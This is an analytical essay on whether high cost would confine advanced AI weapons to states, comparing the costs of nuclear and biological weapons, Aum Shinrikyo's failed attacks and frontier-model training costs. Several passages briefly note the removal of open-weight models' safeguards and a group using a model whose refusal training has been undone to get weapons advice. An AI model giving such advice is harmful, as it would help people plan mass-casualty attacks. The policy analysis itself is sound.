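# Would the cost of advanced AI weapons restrict them to nation-states, and would that make their use less likely?

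## What is the claim, and what counts as an advanced AI weapon?

An advanced AI weapon is an AI system that selects and attacks targets, carries out cyberattacks, or supplies the expertise to make another weapon with large-scale effects. People debating who will have such weapons often start by comparing them with nuclear weapons, which only a handful of governments have built. This is partly because a bomb takes billions of dollars, years of work, and uranium or plutonium that almost nobody can obtain. The claim is that if AI weapons cost as much, only governments will have them, and governments will mostly leave them unused.

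### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the claim runs:

1. Advanced AI weapons are expensive.
2. Because they are expensive, only states can build them.
3. Governments can watch other states, deter them (prevent an act by credibly threatening a response) and bargain with them.
4. So the use of these weapons is less likely than it would be if groups outside government held them too.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, says that very high barriers to entry "concentrated capabilities in few hands, enabling coordination". *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists the forms this coordination took: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US–Soviet arms control treaties with their verification rules, early-warning systems, and export controls on missile technology. On that account,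 these measures kept the number of nuclear states low, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945. The list does not include high cost, which may have kept the parties few enough to negotiate but did not remove the need for negotiation.

Each step can be false even if the others are true. For example, the weapons may not be expensive. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes how open-source AI and light, low-power processors make it possible to turn a camera quadcopter into a home-made autonomous weapon.

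Advanced AI weapons may spread beyond governments even if they are expensive. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models actors who weigh what a capability is worth to them against what it costs to acquire. In such a model, a high price excludes anyone who values the weapon at less than that price. It may therefore exclude many governments but not some companies and criminal gangs.

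A group also doesn't have to build a weapon to use it. Russell gives the example of the Kargu, a small attack drone with a claimed autonomous mode that the Turkish firm STM sells. He writes that, according to the UN, non-state actors received Kargus and used them in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. These forces had not built the drones themselves, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2021) notes in *Democratizing Harm* that they fought for Libya's UN-backed government, and that the UN's report is ambiguous on whether the drone ever fired in its autonomous mode.

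States that hold the weapons may also be very hard to monitor. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron signatures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount this episode in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what a system might do.

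A ban on cyberweapons would be even harder to verify. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) points out that a government cannot show an inspector the software flaws it plans to exploit, because disclosure destroys their value, and that an attacker can easily deny an attack. It adds that a non-state actor could plausibly build a military AI cyber agent in future, since the tools are simple compared with a nuclear weapon. A ban would then miss the actors most willing to take risks.

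Finally, even states that others can watch and deter may use the weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "subnuclear" superweapons, such as next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. These would give a state sweeping advantages without removing its victim's nuclear deterrent. A government might well be more willing to use such a weapon than a nuclear one.

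If any step in the argument fails, cost no longer supports the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, because use might stay rare for an unrelated reason, such as good defences.

### Three kinds of weapon

"Are AI weapons expensive?" has no single answer, because the label covers things whose costs differ by orders of magnitude.

Autonomous drones are at the cheap end of advanced AI weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description would count, but not a drone whose remote pilot picks the targets. A swarm is a large number of drones acting together. The AI inside a drone can be very small. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military runs models with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns from data) on a modest processor,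 the NVIDIA Jetson Orin. By the paper's estimate, those models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, and the processor has roughly a fourteenth the power of an H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. These comparisons leave out the airframe and warhead that a weapon also needs.

AI systems that carry out cyberattacks find and exploit flaws in software with little or no human help. They need no raw material, only a capable model, computers to run it, and usually some people who know what to do after breaking in. Their cost therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can start from a model that someone else paid for. States have never had a monopoly on cyberattacks. Kreps wrote in 2021 that non-state actors carry out most of them, some on behalf of governments that want to hide their involvement.

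General models, which can write, program and reason about science across many fields, are the expensive ones. The most capable at any given date are called frontier models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a model can matter as a weapon in two ways. It can guide someone who wants to make a weapon, such as a biological one, or it can give an army an advantage in research, planning and cyber operations all at once. The model only has to be good enough for the task in the first case, but the army's advantage lasts only until its rivals have an equally good model.

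Gupta and Reddie's "LLM Mirage" is the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. For drones, they are plainly right to reject it. Another of their examples is a Chinese-origin set of images for training a model to spot radar and missile parts on US and allied destroyers. This is also object recognition, and a small model that recognises objects cannot guide anyone through growing a pathogen. They add that Chinese firms trained strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export rules. That is good evidence that hardware limits do not fully prevent firms from building such models, but it does not show that a small group could train one.

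### Developing, acquiring and using

The price also depends on whether the money is for training a model, running it or copying it. Engineers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters until the outputs are useful. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For scale, President Biden's executive order on AI set its threshold for models with serious security risks at 10²⁶ operations. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware, which is called inference. The developer pays for training once, inference costs a little each time, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

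AI can be expensive to develop but cheap to acquire because, unlike enriched uranium, it can be copied. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes the partial success of nuclear non-proliferation to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium. Even with that bottleneck, non-proliferation took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

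Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's. It also estimated, in February 2026, that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks.

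Theft is also possible. According to the same report, no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Those attackers are mostly states, so governments would probably gain access through thefts this difficult before gangs did.

A rival can even copy some of a model's skill without obtaining the file, by training a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. American laboratories call attempts to do this by repeatedly querying a model "adversarial distillation attacks", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

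Each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so Russell argues that a small terrorist group can deploy only a few of them but could deploy a very large number of autonomous ones. He sees no practical way to stop the code from spreading, but he thinks governments can detect someone accumulating components in bulk or building an assembly line. The cost barrier (the spending below which an actor cannot obtain a given weapon) may therefore depend on quantity for drones, since almost anyone could obtain a handful but very few could obtain a million. Biological weapons are different because someone with a model's advice must still do the laboratory work. Sytsma expects that inputs of this sort may remain scarce even when the models no longer are.

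### Opposite starting points

On 28 July 2015, researchers released an open letter at an international AI conference that also compared autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons but reached the opposite conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016, the date on the institute's website) calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its central premise is that these weapons "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". It predicts that one major military power will push ahead, an arms race will follow, and all significant military powers will mass-produce the weapons cheaply. The weapons will then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", eventually reaching the black market and the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. A copy kept by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, including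 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Russell all signed.

The letter contains no cost estimate. Its forecast is that the weapons will spread from states to armed groups after armies have made them cheap. The signatories also mention the argument that replacing soldiers with machines lowers the threshold for going to battle by reducing the owner's casualties.

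Kreps wrote for the Brookings Institution that nuclear proliferation was a "comparatively easy" problem because only a wealthy and capable state could combine the money, natural resources and scientific expertise for a bomb, and the states that had done so had strong incentives to stop anyone else. She argued that AI requires less capital, is partly open source, and is developed mainly by companies and universities for civilian purposes, so armed groups can get it through ordinary commerce. She noted that Islamic State was flying small quadcopters that cost $650.

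Some of this is now out of date. Her statement that developing AI does not require specialised scientific knowledge holds for adapting a ready-made image recogniser, but hardly for training a frontier model. She also made an exception for AI that armed forces develop themselves, because outsiders must steal it or get access to it through one of the main producers. That exception favours the cost argument.

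People who expect cost to confine AI point to frontier training instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the nuclear analogy is appealing because of the "sheer physicality, scarcity and cost of frontier AI training", and projects that training runs will cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars if trends continue. At those prices, not every state could afford to build frontier systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their computing power to train competitive models, but acknowledges that they would probably need significantly more investment to keep up.

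The two camps are mostly describing different things. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, but a fixed capability, meaning a set level of performance such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, gets cheaper once someone has reached it. Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of land were enough, so that inspectors would have to watch every landowner. Nuclear technology never developed that way, but she thinks AI does. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* bases its forecast of spreading weapons on the same fall in price, while Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out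 that falling costs also help the largest investors stay ahead. High cost could therefore keep the strongest system in very few hands for a long time but fail to stop an older, still dangerous one from spreading.

### Companies as holders

Much of this dispute is about states and terrorists, but the leading AI systems belong to private companies. Companies are non-state actors in the plain sense that they are outside government, so it is already false that only states can build frontier models. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, count the leading role of private companies among the main differences between AI and the nuclear bomb, which governments led the way in developing. Kreps acknowledges that companies are non-state actors but sets them aside to study groups likely to act maliciously. This suits her purpose but omits the best-equipped non-state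 actors.

This may weaken the argument less than it seems to. A company has offices, a payroll and data centres, and its home government can license it, inspect it or forbid it to sell, none of which is possible with a hidden cell. But foreign governments have much less power over the company, and its home government can lose the power it has. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, warns that an AI provider that becomes too big to fail may erode the US government's power to protect national security, while a more decentralised market makes access to powerful AI harder to control. *AI and Cheap Weapons* even considers a company turning a superintelligent system against its own government, but this is speculative because nobody is known to have such a system.

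The more ordinary difficulty is that an AI company sells the use of its model to many people, whereas a nuclear weapons laboratory works for one government. The people who use an AI capability are usually not the ones who paid to develop it, so they don't have to be rich.

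## What did nuclear and biological weapons cost, and what kept most groups out?

Governments that wanted nuclear weapons had to build large plants, which usually cost billions of dollars. Biological weapons have cost far less, yet almost no group outside government has made one that works. Cost therefore explains only part of why so few governments and groups have had these weapons. The other barriers were a lack of material and a lack of skill, and AI affects those two very differently.

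### The price of a nuclear arsenal

The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, cost about $2 billion at the time. That is hard to convert to today's money because wages, building costs and consumer prices have risen at different rates. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) gives $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices since then, these come to roughly $44 billion, $33 billion and $42 billion in 2025 dollars.

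The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate of about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Spending peaked at 0.4% of US GDP and 1% of the federal budget. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that the same share of GDP would now be about $122 billion a year.

That is close to what all nine nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals in a year. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) put the 2025 total at $119 billion, according to The Straits Times' *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says* (2026). This was 19% more than in 2024 and the most since the group began counting in 2020. ABC Color's *La inversión global en armas nucleares se disparó un 19 %* (2026) gives each country's spending. The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other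 eight combined. China spent $13.5 billion, Britain $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion, France $7.7 billion, India $2.8 billion, Pakistan $1.5 billion, Israel $1.2 billion and North Korea $656 million.

North Korea is poor, so its presence on the list suggests that a determined government can find the money. The smaller figures are rough, since ICAN has to estimate what secretive states spend. They also cover one year of running and expanding an existing arsenal, not the cost of getting a first bomb.

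The best-known estimates of what a first nuclear bomb costs come from *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise the US Congress. It put the cheapest route at about $200 million, or some $450 million in 2025 dollars. That would let a state build one bomb a year if it worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger, secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much, and might still fail or be found out. Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the minimum before the 1991 Gulf War, partly on secrecy and partly on trying several ways of enriching uranium at once.

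The cheapest route cost little more than a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project did, though the comparison is loose because the Americans were in a hurry and built on a much larger scale. Nuclear weapons became cheaper after the first ones were made, as Toner expects of any fixed AI capability, but the price of a bomb, unlike that of an AI capability, has a floor. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even straightforward ways of producing the material domestically would take hundreds of millions of dollars and at least a modest industrial base.

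The $450 million price was effectively available only to states. Thousands of companies could raise that much, but a company cannot build a bomb factory in the open unless its government agrees, and building one in secret costs billions.

The table sets these nuclear programmes beside two biological ones.

| Programme | Cost in 2025 dollars | People | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (nuclear) | $33–44 billion in total | About 130,000 | 1942–46 | Four bombs by August 1945: one tested, two dropped on Japan, one unused |
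| Iraq (nuclear) | Roughly $4.5–9 billion in total | Thousands | Until 1991 | No bomb |
| Pakistan (nuclear) | $1.5 billion in 2025 alone | Not public | 1970s to now | Nuclear-armed |
| North Korea (nuclear) | $656 million in 2025 alone | Not public | Continuing | Nuclear-armed |
| Soviet Union (biological) | No agreed total | Tens of thousands | 1920s to 1992 | A large secret arsenal |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult (biological) | Millions, shared with its chemical weapons work | About a dozen leaders, plus helpers | 1990–93 | No known casualties |

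### Why better knowledge does not make a bomb cheap

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to Brookings, the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, received $1.19 billion of that, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium, received $390 million. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received $74 million, or 4%.

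Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. He argues that Germany failed to build one because it never came close to turning its scientists' understanding into an industry, even though they were not hopelessly behind.

If the Americans had been given the finished design and all the supporting research for free, the project would still have cost about 92% of what it did, because Los Alamos and the separate research budget came to only $144 million. Knowing what would work would have saved somewhat more than $144 million, because the Americans pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel when they didn't know which would succeed. Iraq later duplicated its efforts too. Good advice could therefore save a state a lot of money, but the state would still need at least one plant.

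A small group can't get around this by making a small bomb, because a nuclear weapon with too little fissile material produces no nuclear explosion. The harm from chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, is roughly proportional to the amount released.

Computing power made little difference either. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that designing a first-generation bomb did not require a supercomputer, so restricting supercomputer exports would matter far less than restricting the technology for making fissile material. It thought that a few experienced weapon designers could speed up a programme considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work. An AI model might one day provide some of that guidance. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, which otherwise warns about AI and weapons, accepts that even if expertise were free, a nuclear programme would still have to pay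 for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

Large plants are also easier to find than laboratories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material in states that have renounced the bomb, and an undeclared plant there would probably point to an illegal programme. But Western intelligence agencies missed a large part of Iraq's programme, including an entire enrichment method whose equipment the Iraqis later buried in the desert. The Office of Technology Assessment also worried that newer enrichment methods would need smaller buildings that are harder to spot, although it thought that one of these, laser enrichment, still needed considerable development.

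The other way to avoid the cost of a home-grown programme is to buy or steal ready-made material or a complete weapon. Either could be many times cheaper on the black market. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the agency thought black-market sales of material might be one of the greatest proliferation dangers of the time. As of 1993, it had seen no reliable evidence that smugglers had taken militarily significant quantities out of the former Soviet Union. A leader of Aum Shinrikyo travelled to Russia eight times in 1994, reportedly with $15 million to spend on a nuclear weapon. That would have been a low price for one, but he failed to get one because the owners wouldn't sell.

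### Biological weapons were cheap on paper

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large biological arsenal would cost under $10 million, or about $22 million in 2025 dollars. That is at most a two-hundredth of its estimate for a secret nuclear programme. A substantial chemical arsenal would cost tens of millions, more than a biological arsenal but less than a nuclear programme. According to the agency, dangerous organisms occur in nature, the basic techniques were public, the equipment had commercial uses, and many people had the right training. The main difficulty was keeping the agent potent during storage and delivery.

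On these numbers, cost would have excluded almost no one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) warned in its foreword that such weapons could give "even subnational groups" the ability to kill on a scale that few nations could manage without them.

But the agency based its cost estimates on states, and the $10 million estimate leaves out most of what those governments already had when they started. A government can recruit from its universities, give its scientists years to learn from mistakes and protect them from the police. The Soviet Union did all of this on an enormous scale, largely in secret after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Iraq had a much smaller programme, but admitted in 1995 that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War.

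### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a rich group can do without those advantages. Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government. He draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Yuki, Hough and colleagues that he worked on in its early stages. The study is based on interviews with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row.

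The Aum Shinrikyo cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a US Senate staff report from 1995, put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion. The asset figure is hard to check, and assets can't always be spent like cash. But if the figure is even roughly right, Aum was worth several times the cost of the cheapest nuclear route. It could not use that route because it had no territory where it could build openly.

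Asahara had predicted an apocalypse for years. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes, and he then decided to cause the apocalypse. By then the cult's leaders had killed a member who wanted to leave, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. Bleek thinks that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone in the inner circle to leave.

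The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of liquid from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult turned to anthrax in 1992 and released it in Tokyo the following year, again without any known human casualties. Bleek thinks the attacks most likely failed because Aum never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

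The man in charge, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work on viruses, but both of the agents the cult chose came from bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study of the cult, as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which Endo lacked.

The cult's management and secrecy made things worse. Senior members did much of the work themselves, down to driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. They sprayed the supposed toxin even though it had not harmed the mice they tested it on. Aum also avoided the established collections that supply organisms to laboratories, apparently because it feared that an order could lead the police to it.

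The police themselves were not much of an obstacle to Aum. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building during one of the anthrax releases. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack in 1995. Fear of a raid, however, delayed Aum a lot. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police didn't know existed.

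Aum did better with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By CNAS's count, the attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig argues that chemical weapons were easier because a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe. The equipment was also sold openly. But expertise was still a problem. In late 1994, after an accident shut down its sarin plant, the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers.

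*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that Aum had plenty of resources and lacked only understanding, so technical help would have made its weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. Bleek's account makes this doubtful for the biological weapons. He describes the failure as overdetermined. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves. Its methods of spreading the material were also so crude that few outsiders would have fallen ill. An adviser would have had to solve all of these problems, and the members would have had to follow the advice competently.

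The cult's failure does not show that biological terrorism is impossible. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more disciplined group might do better. He also warns against generalising from one very strange case, though he knows of only one other non-state attempt of this kind, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent them, but he died before any trial, so no court has tested that conclusion. If the FBI is right, he had decades of practice and spent very little money, and he succeeded where the cult had failed despite its wealth.

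### Skill that is hard to write down

Endo lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. For example, an experienced baker can feel when something is wrong with the dough but can't pass on that skill in a recipe.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest case that materials and published methods are not enough to produce biological weapons. Comparing several state programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's, she argues that success also depends on teams whose members have worked together for a long time, and on managers who let them share what they learn. Secrecy damages both, because people who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't correct each other's mistakes. On this view, money alone doesn't remove the barrier for a hidden group, which can hire one expert but not easily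 a whole working laboratory.

Others think that newer biotechnology has lowered this barrier. Machines and commercial services now do work that once required trained people. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, list gene sequencing, gene synthesis, gene editing and automated handling of tiny volumes of liquid among the technologies that could turn digital instructions into physical results. When a machine performs a step, the operator's experience matters less, or not at all.

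The argument is reasonable but old. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that biotechnology allowed small facilities to produce on a large scale. Aum was failing with anthrax that same year, which shows that equipment can be on sale for years before an untrained group is able to use it. Aum's failure doesn't refute the argument, because the tools have improved enormously since then and Endo's team would have used even the tools of 1993 badly. The barrier has probably fallen for people with some laboratory training. It is much less clear how far it has fallen for complete beginners, and researchers have only recently begun trials of what beginners can do in a laboratory with an AI model's help.

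Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons about the next five to ten years. They conclude that AI's effect so far is evolutionary rather than revolutionary. One reason they give for expecting limits is that an AI system can only learn from what somebody has turned into data, and tacit knowledge is, almost by definition, what nobody wrote down. AI could get around this if machines took over the manual steps, or if laboratories recorded their work in enough detail for a model to learn from it. The study rests on expert judgement because there are few cases of anyone using AI for such weapons. AI models have also improved a good deal since it came out in September 2025.

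According to the study, a simpler reason so few groups have tried is that most don't want to. A group that could make an exotic weapon would still have to decide that it was a better use of limited resources than guns and explosives. Even Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to get groups like his to waste their time.

### Which barriers AI could lower

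| Weapon | Money | Material | Skill | What AI could lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Billions for a secret programme | The main barrier: fissile material needs large plants or a willing seller | Many specialists working together | Some of the design work and wasted effort, but not the need for a plant |
| Chemical | Tens of millions for a military arsenal, less for a single attack | Some ingredients are hard to buy | Trained chemists can mostly follow published methods | Planning and finding mistakes |
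| Biological | About $22 million or less for a large arsenal | Dangerous strains exist in nature but are hard to obtain without leaving a trail | The main barrier: hands-on experience and a team that works well | Planning and finding mistakes, and manual skill only where machines do the work |

AI therefore threatens to lower the barrier to biological weapons more than the barrier to nuclear ones. If expert advice became free, a nuclear programme would save a modest share of its budget, whereas a biological programme would get help with expertise, which is what it is most likely to lack.

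Free advice from an AI model might help a hidden group more than a government. A government can hire specialists and let them train each other. A group like Aum takes a risk with every outsider it approaches, because the person may refuse, as the Russian engineers did, or go to the police. A model running on the group's own computers would avoid both risks if nobody had trained it to refuse, or if the group could undo that training. But the group would still need people who can do the lab work well and report their results honestly, and leaders who listen to them. Aum's leaders sent out the spray trucks even though the test mice had stayed healthy.

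## What does it cost to build a frontier AI system?

Training one of the largest AI models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps more than a billion. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for experiments, staff and the next model. Computing alone now costs such a developer tens of billions of dollars a year, more than any government except that of the United States spends on nuclear weapons. AI developers use most of their research computing to find out what works, whereas the Manhattan Project spent most of its budget on producing fissile material.

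### From operations to dollars

Developers train AI models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do a great many calculations at once. Cloud companies rent these out by the hour, so anyone who knows how many operations a training run took can estimate its cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, use this formula:

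cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip and its H800 variant. At 30% utilisation, one of these chips performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 468 million GPU-hours and cost about $0.9 billion at $2 an hour. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $6 million.

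| Training run | GPU-hours | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 million | 1,200 | $6 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the size of GPT-4) | 20 million | 8,200 | $39 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the threshold in President Biden's executive order) | 94 million | 39,000 | $190 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 468 million | 195,000 | $0.9 billion |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Its row gives the price of repeating the training run on these terms, not what OpenAI paid at the time. The largest run in the table is slightly bigger than the one that trained Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that training Grok 3 took around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model known at the time.

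These estimates are rough. Denain and Wu allow for prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35%, which would put the largest run between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the model has to generate the attempts. At 10% utilisation, each operation costs three times as much as at 30%, so two models with the same FLOP count can cost very different amounts.

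Rental prices also overstate what some developers pay. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that pricing training runs at cloud rates gave costs about twice as high, on average, as adding up the electricity and the wear on hardware that the developer owned. This difference matters more for Google, which has its own chips, than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), own very little of the hardware they use.

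Anyone who can't rent chips needs far more money upfront to buy them. At about $45,000 per H100, the price implied by Berg and Ho's figures, the 195,000 chips for the largest run would cost almost $9 billion. Renting them for 100 days costs only about a tenth as much because the owner can reuse or sell them afterward. But a government under sanctions, or a criminal gang that no cloud company would knowingly serve, would have to raise the full $9 billion and find a seller. Even the $6 million run would need more than $50 million worth of chips.

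### What the final run leaves out

The formula covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that, a developer runs experiments of various sizes, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated this earlier work's share of the cost at three companies.

| Company | Period | Computing power for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
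|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | About $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the total from each company's documents and used the formula to estimate the cost of the models it released over a period of the same length, starting one quarter later. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

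In all three cases, most of the money went on something other than the final runs. A company that could learn from others which ideas work would not have to repeat all that exploration. If OpenAI had known everything in advance, it could have saved up to 90% of its research computing in 2024, whereas a finished bomb design would have saved the Manhattan Project about 8%. Knowledge is therefore worth much more to a latecomer in AI than it was to one in nuclear weapons, and it is hard to contain. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that rivals can distil a leading model or learn from its release that something is possible.

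Nine-tenths is an upper limit, though, and the two followers in the study fell far short of it. If followers could skip most of the exploration, final runs should take up a much larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is larger, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, although that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share looks too high because its total omits the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three data points can't settle the matter.

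The difference in absolute spending is more informative. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI did on research computing, and Z.ai spent about a twenty-third. Neither company was at the frontier, but both had models good enough to sell, and both listed on a stock exchange. Most governments and thousands of companies could afford to spend $200 million.

Developing a frontier model requires spending on staff and energy as well as computing power. Cottier and colleagues broke down the cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting experiments as well as final training runs. Hardware made up 47–67% of the cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figure includes shares in the company, which can be worth a great deal to a researcher who joins early.

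Few people have experience of training the largest models, and companies compete hard to hire them. In late 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government paying civil-service salaries would struggle to match those offers, though it might still attract people in wartime, as the Manhattan Project did. Even a newcomer with enough money for the chips can't quickly hire a team that has already trained a large model and knows how training runs go wrong.

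### What the newest models cost

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 (range 2.0 to 3.1). They predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

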